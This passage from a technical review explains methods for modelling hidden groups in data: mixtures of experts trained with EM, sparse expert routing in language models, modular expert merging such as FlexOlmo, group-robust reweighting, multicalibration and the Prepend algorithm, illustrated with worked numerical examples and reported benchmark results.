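Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, replaced these small steps with larger ones. They treated the label showing which expert produced each case as missing data. If the labels were known, the problem would split into easily solved parts: a separate regression for each expert and a classifier that predicts the label from the input. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the probability of each label and using those probabilities to refit the regressions and the classifier.

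- In the expectation step, compute h_i for every case from the current experts and gate.
- In the maximisation step, refit each expert to all the cases, weighting each case by h_i, and refit the gate to predict the h_i from the inputs.

For an expert that consists of one slope, the refit is simply

slope of expert i = Σ h_i x y / Σ h_i x²

where the sums run over all cases. If every h_i were 0 or 1, these would be separate models for known groups. Each round raises the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed outcomes, or leaves it unchanged.

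Jordan and Jacobs tested EM on a simulated robot arm with four joints. The models predicted the arm's accelerations from its position, its speed and the forces applied to it. The mixture had 16 linear experts and a tree of gates that each divided the cases between two branches. Errors are relative to the error from always predicting the average.

| Method | Relative error on test data | Passes through the training data |
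|---|---|---|
| One linear model | 0.31 | 1 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| Mixture of experts with EM | 0.10 | 35 |
| Decision tree, splits on one input | 0.17 | – |
| Decision tree, splits on combinations of inputs | 0.13 | – |

The mixture matched the ordinary network's accuracy with far fewer passes. The network's averages also exclude the five of its ten runs that never reached a reasonable error. Jordan and Jacobs suggested that soft boundaries give mixtures an advantage over trees because cases near a boundary contribute to the experts on both sides, which reduces variance.

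### The vowel experiment

Jacobs and colleagues (1991) tested the original design on recordings of four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children. The inputs were the first two formants, the frequencies at which the vocal tract resonates most strongly. They trained the models on 50 speakers and tested them on the other 25. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary between vowels. The ordinary networks had roughly as many parameters as the mixtures.

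| Model | Correct, training | Correct, test | Average passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 4 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,124 |
| Mixture of 8 experts | 88% | 90% | 1,083 |
| Network with 6 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,209 |
| Network with 12 hidden units | 88% | 90% | 2,435 |

The mixtures needed about half as many passes but were no more accurate. Training stopped for every model at the same squared error, which makes similar accuracy likely. All the models used plain gradient descent with a fixed step size, so the difference in speed may not hold with modern training methods.

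The experts specialised by vowel rather than by kind of speaker, although the same vowel has different formants when a man, a woman or a child pronounces it. The four vowels formed two pairs whose members were hard to tell apart, and some experts separated one pair while others separated the other. In one run, two experts shared a pair because the best boundary between its vowels was slightly curved, and two straight pieces fitted it better than one. One therefore can't infer the number of kinds of speaker, or even of pairs of vowels, from the number of active experts.

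Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, got a different division by changing the gate's input. They used ten vowels from 75 speakers. With only formants as input, the mixture again divided the cases by type of vowel. When the gate received the speaker's identity instead, the experts divided the cases roughly into men, women and children, although the model had no labels for these groups. One expert took 84% of the men, another took 87% of the children, and a third took 43% of the women. Most of the other women went to the men's or children's expert.

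The mixtures were also more accurate this time. Given formants alone, they misclassified 15.1% of vowels from new speakers, compared with 23.3% for single networks. But the single networks also misclassified 21.8% of the vowels in their training data, so at least part of their error came from the training methods of the time, which failed to find a good fit.

### Mixtures of regressions and the limit on prediction

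A mixture of experts becomes a mixture of linear regressions when the gate ignores the inputs and the experts are linear. Each case comes from group g with a fixed probability and follows that group's line, plus noise. *Estimating the Coefficients of a Mixture of Two Linear Regressions* (2017) explains that such models describe different linear relationships across unobserved groups in a population.

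Finding the groups in past data doesn't necessarily improve predictions for new cases. Return to the 900 cases with a slope of +1 and 100 with a slope of −1, and delete the group column. Suppose a mixture recovers both slopes and both shares perfectly. The inputs have the same distribution in the two groups, so x reveals nothing about the group of a new case, and the mean prediction is

0.9 × x + 0.1 × (−x) = 0.8x

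This is the pooled regression line again, with the same overall excess error of 0.36, because, as Jordan and Jacobs note, a mixture of linear experts whose gate ignores the input is itself a linear model.

The mixture does improve the predicted spread. At x = 3, the pooled line predicts 2.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.17, the same as at every other x, so it gives a negative outcome a probability of 2%. The mixture predicts a 90% chance of an outcome near 3 and a 10% chance of one near −3, so it gives a negative outcome the correct probability of 10%. The difference could matter a great deal if negative outcomes are dangerous.

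Yes-or-no outcomes lack even this advantage, because their distribution depends only on the probability of a yes. If two latent groups are equally common at some input and have risks of 10% and 50%, the outcomes there have the same distribution as those from a single group with a risk of 30%.

When the input carries information about the group, the best possible gate outputs the probability of each group given x. The mixture's mean prediction then equals that of the best pooled model without the group attribute. A mixture of experts is therefore one way to build a flexible pooled model. It may need less data than another flexible model if the true pattern consists of a few simple relationships, but it can't recover information that the inputs lack.

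Past outcomes for the same person can supply that information. Suppose each person belongs permanently to one of the two groups, the noise has a variance of 1, and someone with x = 1 has an outcome of −1. The probability that this person belongs to the small group rises from 10% to 45%. A second outcome of −1 at the same input raises it to 86%. Together, the two outcomes lower the prediction for the next outcome at x = 1 from 0.8 to −0.72. Nowlan and Hinton applied the same principle by using three labelled utterances from each new speaker to choose an expert for that speaker. The chosen experts misclassified only 6.4% of the other 17 utterances from each speaker.

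### Identifying the groups

Before trusting latent groups, a modeller should check whether the data could distinguish them from other explanations. A model is identifiable if different sets of parameters always produce different distributions of data, except when they differ only in how the groups are named.

Suppose x is always 0 or 1 and there are two equally large groups. At x = 0, half of the outcomes lie around 0 and half around 2. At x = 1, half lie around 1 and half around 3. The groups could equally well follow two parallel lines, one from 0 to 1 and the other from 2 to 3, or two crossing lines, one from 0 to 3 and the other from 2 to 1. No number of cases at these two inputs can distinguish the two possibilities. A few cases at x = 2 would, since the parallel lines predict outcomes near 2 and 4 and the crossing lines predict outcomes near 6 and 0. Unequal group sizes would also distinguish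 them, because the larger cluster at each input would have to belong to the larger group.

Identifiability also depends on assumptions about the noise. If a single group's outcomes are skewed, two bell curves will usually fit them better than one, so the fitted mixture will have two components even though there is only one group.

### Local optima and unused experts

EM stops at a point where no small change raises the likelihood, but a better solution may exist elsewhere. In the opposite-slope example, if both experts start with the same slope, they fit every case equally well, so every h_i equals the gate's weight. Each refit then gives both experts the pooled slope of 0.8, and they never separate. Builders therefore run EM many times from random starting values and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. They also need to prevent an expert with its own noise variance from fitting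 a single case exactly and shrinking that variance towards zero, which would make the likelihood grow without limit.

Guarantees exist mainly for simple cases. *Global Convergence of EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Two Component Linear Regression* (Kwon, Qian and colleagues, 2018) proves that EM converges from a random start when there are two lines, and notes that it can fail with three or more. According to *Statistical analysis for a penalized EM algorithm in high-dimensional mixture linear regression* (2023), the strong guarantees often assume two equally large groups with exactly opposite coefficients. The groups of 900 and 100 cases would violate the equal-size assumption. According to *On Learning Mixture of Linear Regressions in the Non-Realizable Setting* (2022), earlier theory also assumes that the data really come from such a mixture, and much of it requires inputs that follow a standard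 bell curve.

Some experts may end up unused. In every run of the vowel experiment, which used four or eight experts, all but two or three had weights of practically zero. Nowlan and Hinton saw this as a benefit because it removes unnecessary parameters. It can also be a failure, if one expert performs better early in training, receives most of the cases, and leaves the others too little data to improve.

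The builder still has to choose how many experts to start with. The likelihood on the training data can't be used for this, because adding an expert never lowers the maximum likelihood. One can instead compare the likelihood on held-out cases, or penalize each parameter. Under a common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, the log-likelihood must rise by half the natural logarithm of the number of cases for every parameter added. With 1,000 cases, another line adds three parameters (its intercept, slope and share), so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by at least 10.4. Neither method shows that the groups are real, since extra experts also help to approximate a single curve that applies to everybody.

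### Trees and jointly learned groups

A model-based tree divides cases with explicit rules instead of a gate. It fits a regression to all the cases, checks whether the coefficients change along each variable, splits on the variable with the clearest change, and repeats this within each part. Bijak and Thomas used a related method, LOTUS, for credit scoring. A model-based tree can find groups that an ordinary tree overlooks. An ordinary tree gained nothing by first splitting the 900 and 100 cases by group, but if each part has its own regression line, that split reduces the total squared error by 1,000 × 0.36 = 360. The rules are easy to read, but the tree can only split on recorded variables.

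*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness Without Harm* (2025) proposes a method closer to a mixture of experts. A neural network with 100 hidden units assigns each case to a group, and each group has its own logistic regression. The network and the regressions are trained together. The method is designed for rationality and envy-freeness, as Ustun and colleagues' method is for recorded groups.

With two groups, the simplified objective for a case assigned to group 1 is, apart from a constant factor,

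−3 × (loss of group 1's model) + 1 × (loss of group 2's model)

and training maximises it. Each case therefore makes its own group's model more accurate and the other group's model less accurate for that case. In a 1991 mixture, by contrast, an expert with a weight near zero on a case hardly changes. The second term makes envy-freeness easier to satisfy, because it makes the other group's model less attractive, but it does so without helping anyone. The method also needs a penalty that favours groups of equal size, because without it the network tended to put most cases in one group.

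The table gives the average accuracy on test data over five random splits. The recorded attribute was race for the first two outcomes, sex for credit risk and age for bank deposits.

| Outcome | One pooled model | One model per recorded group | Two learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 81.3% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 81.4% | 79.9% | 81.9% |
| Credit risk | 70.7% | 65.9% | 74.2% |
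| Opening a bank deposit | 88.9% | 88.8% | 90.2% |

Dividing people by a recorded attribute did worse than pooling each time, while the learned groups did better than pooling without using that attribute. But the pooled and recorded-group models were plain logistic regressions, and the learned-group model contained a neural network, so some of the gain could come from its flexibility. The paper doesn't include a pooled neural network of similar size, which would have been a fairer comparison. The learned-group model's settings were also those with the best fairness results on each dataset, which may make the method look better than it is.

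The learned groups were hard to summarise. On a fifth dataset, about rearrest, one group had an unusually large share of non-white men under 45 and the other of non-white women aged 25 to 45. Assigning people in these two categories by hand and everyone else at random gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for dividing people by race and 64.7% for the learned groups. Most of the gain therefore came from something other than the pattern people could see.

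### Sparse mixtures in language models

Many large language models contain mixtures of experts, but for a different reason. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary model, every layer includes a feed-forward network that processes all tokens. A sparse mixture replaces that network with many parallel networks, called experts, which may be smaller. A gating network called a router selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each such layer and uses eight per token.

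The purpose is to save computation. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, cite designs that use only 2% to 15% of their parameters on any input. The model can therefore store much more than it has to compute with at each step. If T is the set of selected experts, the layer's output is

Σ_(i in T) p_i(x) E_i(x)

where E_i(x) is the output of expert i. This adds up the experts' outputs, as the blend error does, so the selected experts learn to complement one another. The router also makes a new choice for every token in every layer, where a 1991 gate made one choice per case.

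Unused experts waste memory, so developers usually add a load-balancing loss, which penalizes uneven use. Lasy and colleagues point out that when a training batch contains text on only a few subjects, spreading its tokens over all the experts forces tokens on the same subject to go to different experts.

### Whether experts specialise by subject

In 2026, researchers tested in several ways whether experts specialise by subject, with one for medicine and another for law, and reached conclusions that at first seem to conflict.

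Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted exam questions into nine subject areas and compared the experts used most for each subject in three models. The overlap between two subjects, measured as shared experts divided by all experts on either list, averaged about 0.87, which for lists of eight means sharing more than seven on average. They call the shared experts a "standing committee" and say it handles logic and syntax, while less-used experts deal with subject knowledge. However, the questions were all multiple-choice, and by default the analysis used the router's choice at the last token, where questions on different subjects may look much alike.

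Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, had a language model describe what each of hundreds of experts responded to, then checked the descriptions on new text. Many experts performed a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Lasy and colleagues instead took the 20 text features that best predicted the use of each expert and assigned each feature to one of about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert on a single topic would have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features chosen at random would cover about 17 clusters. The average was about 11 in both models they tested, so the experts were more coherent than chance but still covered many unrelated topics.

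Other work found experts that specialise in recognisable subjects. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) describes one expert for which 87% of the sampled features concerned the programming language Java, and others devoted to geometry or system administration. *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) found experts specialised in mathematics in four models, clustered in certain layers. The layer affects specialisation because, according to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), the router responds to a token's internal representation, which changes from layer to layer and only sometimes matches the subject of the text.

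In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reconcile much of this by examining neurons, the many small units that make up each expert. For each of nine kinds of text, they listed the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most. Across six models, lists from two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, while lists from different kinds shared 15% to 24%. So the models do process different kinds of text differently, but the neurons for one kind are in experts that also process other kinds.

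The mixing was uneven, with 13% to 23% of the experts holding most of the neurons important only to a given kind of text. The router used those experts more on matching text, by 4 percentage points in one model and 14 to 26 in the other five. Format also mattered. Lists for multiple-choice and free-text tasks on the same subject shared only 35% of their neurons on average, which supports the worry about using exam questions alone.

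The router's choices are a poor substitute for group labels for finding latent groups, because they reflect wording, grammar, format and the need to use the experts evenly, as well as subject.

### Models assembled from separate experts

Builders can also decide in advance which data each expert is trained on. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals or publishers. Each organisation starts from the same model, trained on public text. It places a copy of the model's feed-forward networks beside the frozen original and trains only the copy and a router entry that represents its kind of text. Because every expert was trained alongside the same public one, the experts can be joined without training on the combined data. Builders can then tune the router on public text that resembles the private data.

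The table shows test scores for a version with public text, mathematics, educational text and code. The average covers eight sets of tasks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Mathematics model alone | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code model alone | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Weighted average of the separate models' outputs | 21.2 | 22.3 | 43.4 |
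| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Joint training, twice the computation, all the data | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

The separate models did well on their own subject and often badly on others. Combining them in FlexOlmo kept the gains in mathematics and gave a better average than any of them. It also outperformed a mixture trained jointly with the same amount of computation by 1.5 points, though that gap is not decisive with 100 questions per subtask. Joint training on all the data was clearly better, but needed twice the computation and access to everyone's text.

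Coordination during training was essential. Without the frozen public expert beside them, the experts diverged and the average fell to 38.8, even though the builders merged them in the same way. Keeping the experts separate also lets an organisation withdraw by removing its own. In a larger version, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but barely affected unrelated tasks. However, privacy isn't complete. Given the beginnings of documents from the mathematics data, FlexOlmo reproduced long passages from 0.7% of them, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen that data.

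This approach suits text because the subject is usually clear from the input, so the router can choose a suitable expert. A page of equations, for example, looks different from a news article. If two hospitals had patients with similar records but different risks, the router would have much less information for choosing between experts.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the method to later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. They trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, joined them to a frozen copy of the original model, and then trained only the router, on 5% of the instruction data. The combined model averaged 49.1 over seven categories. A single model retrained on all the new instruction data averaged 47.8, and one whose retraining also repeated an earlier stage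 averaged 50.5.

The fuller retraining led mainly because of its higher scores in code, 59.6 against 49.9, and in chat. The merged model scored higher on safety, 94.0 against 90.4, and about the same in mathematics. It also had five sets of feed-forward networks, while the retrained models had one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate training. The merged model lost some of its original chat ability, with its score falling from 48.9 to 38.7. Its main advantage is easier maintenance, because a builder can replace the code expert by retraining only that expert and the router.

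Both methods require someone to define the subjects beforehand, and Ai2, which developed FlexOlmo, acknowledges that FlexOlmo's structure could only be as good as those categories. Ai2's *EMO* (2026) removes this requirement with a small change to the router, which now selects a pool of experts for each document and requires every token in the document to use experts from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, *EMO* encourages groups of experts to specialise by subject without subject labels. Ai2 reports that 12.5% of the experts are enough for near-full performance on a given task. As with the speakers' identities in the vowel data, information about which cases belong together changed the groups that the gate found.

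## Reweighting and correcting a single model

A builder can use one pooled model instead of training several experts, and either change how much each group counts in training or correct the model's predictions afterwards. When the groups need different slopes and the model has just one, reweighting only moves error from one group to another. Corrections that use the group attribute can give each group its own relationship.

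### Reweighting

Ordinary training averages the error over all cases, so large groups dominate. Reweighting gives each group a weight w_g and minimises

Σ_g w_g × (average error on group g)

The usual choice is to give each group the same total weight. In the earlier example with 900 cases of slope +1 and 100 of slope −1, each small-group case then counts nine times as much as a large-group case. The two slopes cancel, so the fitted slope moves from 0.8 to 0. The excess error rises from 0.04 to 1 in the large group and falls from 3.24 to 1 in the small one. Overall, it rises from 0.36 to 1.

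Equal weights also make the fit less precise when the groups follow the same relationship, because, as with FAIR, they give the small group's noise more influence. The fitted slope then has the same variance as in an unweighted fit to 360 cases, even though the data contain 1,000.

### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. It looks for the model that minimises

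max over g of (average error on group g)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave an algorithm that does this for large neural networks. Each update has two steps:

1. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its error), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Move the model's parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the weighted error.

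The opposite-slope example starts at the pooled slope of 0.8, with equal weights, a noise variance of 1 and both step sizes at 0.1. The errors are 1.04 in the large group and 4.24 in the small one, so the small group's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.58. The second step then lowers the slope from 0.8 to 0.61, which raises the large group's excess error from 0.04 to 0.15 and lowers the small group's from 3.24 to 2.59. Over many updates the average slope approaches 0, where the two groups' errors are equal and any change in the slope would increase one of them.

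Group DRO's objective uses total error, including noise. Suppose the noise variance in the large group were 5 instead of 1. That group's error would then be at least 5 at any slope, and exactly 5 at a slope of +1, where the small group's error is also 5. Group DRO would therefore set the slope to +1 and leave the small group with an excess error of 4, which is higher than under ordinary training.

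Group DRO needs group labels in the training data but not at prediction time. Related methods need no group labels at all, because they give more weight to whichever cases the model predicts worst. In a regression simulation, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) found that such methods fell between ordinary training and an estimator designed for the worst-off group. Ordinary training had the lowest average error but the highest minority error, while the other estimator reduced minority error but increased average error.

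### Benchmarks for worst-group training

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the answer. Each combination of answer and irrelevant feature is a group. In Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds have a water background, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" usually appear with a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over all cases and for the worst group.

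| Data | Ordinary training: average / worst | Equal group weights: average / worst | Group DRO: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

These gains are much larger than any possible in the opposite-slope example, because here a single function can be right for every group. A duck has the same features on any background, so the model only has to stop relying on the background. The results are therefore weak evidence about groups that need different predictions for the same input.

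The gains also depended on keeping the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, because a network that makes no training errors has none left to reweight. When Sagawa and colleagues trained to that point on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, group DRO reached 86.7% and ordinary training 37.8%. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) is, judging by its title, negative about a wider family of reweighting methods. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training on the average error.

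*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that group DRO does not directly control performance on a group missing from its list, and can perform worse on that group than ordinary training would. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most existing robust methods lost a lot of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changed. Tuning is also difficult because worst-group accuracy on held-out data is noisy. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), with eight groups, choosing settings by average accuracy gave slightly better worst-group accuracy on test data than choosing them by worst-group accuracy. Averaging over the three worst groups worked better than using only the worst one.

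Defenders reply that ordinary training can fail so badly that some protection is necessary. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports worst-group accuracies close to zero for ordinary training. Its variant of group DRO, which also allows for uncertainty about each group's distribution, kept worst-group accuracy above 60% on census income data even when the mix of environments was extreme. Boosted trees may be a stronger baseline for tabular data, as the title of *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) suggests. That paper compared them with group DRO and several other robust and fairness methods. The two approaches are hard to combine because the robust losses need a model that gradient steps can adjust, such as a neural network.

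For some purposes, correcting the outputs may matter more than changing the training. A classifier can output a set of answers that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) found that when each group had its own threshold for including an answer, the worst group's sets contained the true answer about equally often under every training method. Robust training still tended to make that group's sets smaller, and so more useful. The comparison included only three to five methods per setting, too few to rank them.

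### Multicalibration

Calibration by group, described earlier as a diagnostic, can also be a target. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, call a model multicalibrated if, for every group S in a chosen collection and every predicted probability v,

| v − (average true probability among members of S with prediction v) | ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. They allow exceptions for up to a fraction α of each group. The collection can include any group that a simple rule identifies, and the groups can overlap.

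Their procedure divides the predictions into narrow bands, such as 30% to 35%, and then repeats three steps:

1. Look for a group and a band in which the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than the tolerance, ignoring combinations with too few people.
2. Add the difference to the prediction of everyone in that group and band.
3. Search again with the new predictions, and stop when no such combination remains.

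Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 400 patients, with 100 patients in each row below. The collection of groups contains women, men, older people and younger people, but no combinations of sex and age.

| Patients | True risk | Original prediction | After correcting by sex | After correcting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 20% | 30% | 25% | 20% |
| Younger women | 30% | 30% | 35% | 30% |
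| Older men | 30% | 30% | 25% | 30% |
| Older women | 40% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

The women's average risk is 35%, so the first correction adds five points to all their predictions. This temporarily worsens the predictions for younger women. After the men's correction, only women have a prediction of 35%, so the procedure can correct older women separately by selecting older people with that prediction.

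The process stops because every correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. If a correction applies to a share s of the population and shifts its predictions by their average error δ, the mean squared distance from the truth falls by exactly sδ². The women's correction, for example, reduces it by 0.5 × 0.05² = 0.00125. A model that starts by predicting 50% for everyone has a mean squared distance of at most 0.25, so if each correction covers at least 1% of people and shifts their predictions by at least five points, there can be at most 10,000 corrections. With real data, δ is an estimate, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove how many cases are needed to make it accurate enough. The same argument explains why multicalibration needn't reduce accuracy, although requiring equal error rates can.

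In the opposite-slope example, multicalibration can recover both groups' relationships, which reweighting can't (the correction works the same way for numerical outcomes). At x = 1, the pooled model predicts 0.8 but the small group's average outcome is −1, so the procedure would lower the small group's predictions in that band by 1.8. It would make similar corrections in the other bands. These corrections also add variance. If the bands divide the small group's 100 cases into ten equal parts, noise alone adds about 0.1 to the group's squared error, compared with 0.01 for a separate line with one slope to estimate.

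The result also depends on the starting model. If the builder first applies group DRO, the model predicts zero for everyone. Each group's average outcome is also zero, so the procedure makes no correction, as in the earlier calibration example.

The amount of data needed grows quickly as the tolerance α shrinks. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that standard correction procedures need a number of cases roughly proportional to 1/α⁴, and that the best possible rate is 1/α³. Halving the tolerance therefore takes 16 times as much data, or eight times at best. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) proves that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model.

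### Prepend and overlapping groups

Multicalibration removes bias from the predictions. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, set a different target, which is that for every group g

error of f on g ≤ error on g of the best model in the class for g + ε_g

where ε_g is a tolerance that can be larger for small groups. Their method, Prepend, begins with the pooled model. In each round it searches all pairs of a group and a model for the pair that would improve most on the current predictions for that group, after subtracting the tolerance. If the improvement exceeds the tolerance, Prepend puts a new rule at the top of a list: for members of this group, use this model. Otherwise it stops.

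With a tolerance of 0.1, the opposite-slope example needs one rule, because a slope of −1 improves the small group's error by 3.24. The result is

- if the case belongs to the small group, predict −x
- otherwise, predict 0.8x

The large group's error could still fall by 0.04, which is less than the tolerance. The overall excess error falls from 0.36 to 0.036. With a tolerance of 0.01, Prepend would also add a rule for the large group, giving each group its own model. Prepend would also have found the two slopes if it had started with a model that predicts zero for everyone, because it compares errors instead of testing for bias.

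When groups overlap, each case uses the highest rule that applies to it. Suppose the list has a rule for women and Prepend puts a rule for people over 60 above it. Women over 60 then get the model for people over 60, which may raise the error for women as a whole. If the increase is large enough, a later round puts another rule for women on top. Ustun and colleagues' recursive decoupling instead divides people into groups that don't overlap.

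The rules can't keep overriding one another indefinitely, because each new rule lowers the overall training error by at least the group's share of cases times its tolerance. For example, if the pooled model has a training error of 20%, every group contains at least 10% of cases and the tolerance is five points, each rule lowers the overall error by at least half a point, so there can be at most 40 rules.

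Fitting a model to each group and ranking the models in advance, for example by group size or accuracy, can fail because the right order depends on what happens where the groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu prove this by constructing two populations with the same group sizes and the same error for every model in every group. Any ranked list that works in one population gives some group in the other an error at least 12.5 percentage points higher than that of its best model.

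Their guarantee for new cases is weaker than the one for training data. If a group's share of the data stays fixed, Prepend's bound on the group's extra error shrinks with the cube root of the group's size, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases. A more complicated algorithm that chooses among the models at random needs only four times as many, about the same as a separate model needs. The constants are also large. With 32 groups, ten coefficients that can each take 11 values and a smallest group that makes up 10% of the data, Prepend's bound for that group drops below 100% only once the group has about 3.5 million cases, so in practice a builder would have to check each rule on held-out data. Searching every pair of group and model can also be slow, and Tosh and Hsu leave open whether a fast general method exists.

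### Whether correction improves on ordinary training

Multicalibration has been tested more thoroughly. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared it with ordinary training on five tabular, two image and two language datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. Correction usually needs cases that the model hasn't been fitted to, so on the tabular datasets they reserved between 5% and 100% of the training data for correction. The uncorrected models could use all the training data. In total, the researchers ran the correction algorithms more than 45,000 times.

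The table gives the worst group's calibration error, roughly the average gap between predicted probability and observed rate, when predicting medical visits from US survey data. Isotonic regression is an older correction that passes every group's predictions through the same rising curve.

| Model | Uncorrected | Multicalibration, 2017 procedure | Multicalibration, newer procedure | Isotonic regression |
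|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Multicalibration did not significantly help the three models that were already well calibrated, but it greatly helped the other three. The 2017 procedure has the same error for every model, probably because its best setting used all the data for correction and none to train the original model. If so, its results are for a model that the procedure built from scratch. The procedure's accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network.

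Correction reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 on mortgage data, but the setting with the lowest calibration error lowered the neural network's accuracy by about two points. On images and text, the 2017 procedure helped in five of six cases. It reduced the worst group's error from 0.07 to 0.02 for one network used to detect cancer in tissue images. These datasets were larger, so more cases were available for correction. Isotonic regression did better than the 2017 procedure on one text task, with an error of 0.032 compared with 0.043.

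In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion that simple methods are often good enough. Their method, developed at Meta, fits boosted trees that take the model's current prediction as an extra input. It repeats this with each new prediction until the error on held-out data stops falling. The model builder lists attributes, such as age and country, and the trees find the groups. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error of a logistic regression by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the 2017 procedure. For the groups that Hansen and colleagues had defined, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36% respectively.

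Hansen and colleagues report the size of the worst group's error, while the main measure in *MCGrad* is the strength of the statistical evidence that some group has an error. With millions of cases, as in the largest of the 11 datasets, even a tiny error produces strong evidence. The logistic regression was also a weak starting point. Boosted trees with the same inputs are a better model, so some of the improvement may have little to do with calibration. Boosted trees trained on all the data from the start would have been a useful comparison.

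The results from Meta's own systems are harder to explain that way. On one platform, the models were already boosted trees with a simple calibration step, and replacing that step with MCGrad significantly improved 24 of 27 in live tests. On another platform, MCGrad improved log loss for 89% of 120 models, though the median improvement was only 1.4%. In a second round with 65 models, the median improvement was 0.9%, and log loss rose by at least 1.75% for the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues attribute most of the failures to mistakes in how teams had set up their training and test data, and warn that MCGrad may do harm if the population changes after training.

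*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) found that correction generally lowered multicalibration error further, but only slightly when ordinary training had already made it low. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) helps explain why. It proves that a large enough network with the lowest possible loss for its size must be nearly multicalibrated for every group that some smaller network can identify. Otherwise, a slightly larger network could include the correction and reduce the loss. But Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that the theorem doesn't specify how much smaller that network has to be, and real training rarely finds the lowest possible loss. A builder therefore still has to measure calibration by group before deciding whether a correction is worth the data it uses.

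## Whether a larger pooled model makes separate models unnecessary

Methods like multicalibration correct a pooled model after training. A stronger claim is that a large enough pooled model needs neither corrections nor separate models, because it can infer from its inputs which relationship applies. This is possible in principle because, as earlier sections showed, a flexible enough pooled model loses no accuracy at inputs that reveal the group. The most developed version of the argument comes from forecasting.

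### One function for many time series

Suppose a shop wants to forecast the sales of each of its products. It can fit a separate function to each product's past sales, or it can fit one function to the past sales of all its products. Forecasters call the separate models local and the pooled model global. Both kinds of model predict a product's future sales from that product's own past sales.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2021), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, prove that one function can reproduce any set of separate forecasts. If X_i is the history of series i and f_i is the function fitted to it, some function g satisfies

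g(X_i) = f_i(X_i) for every series i

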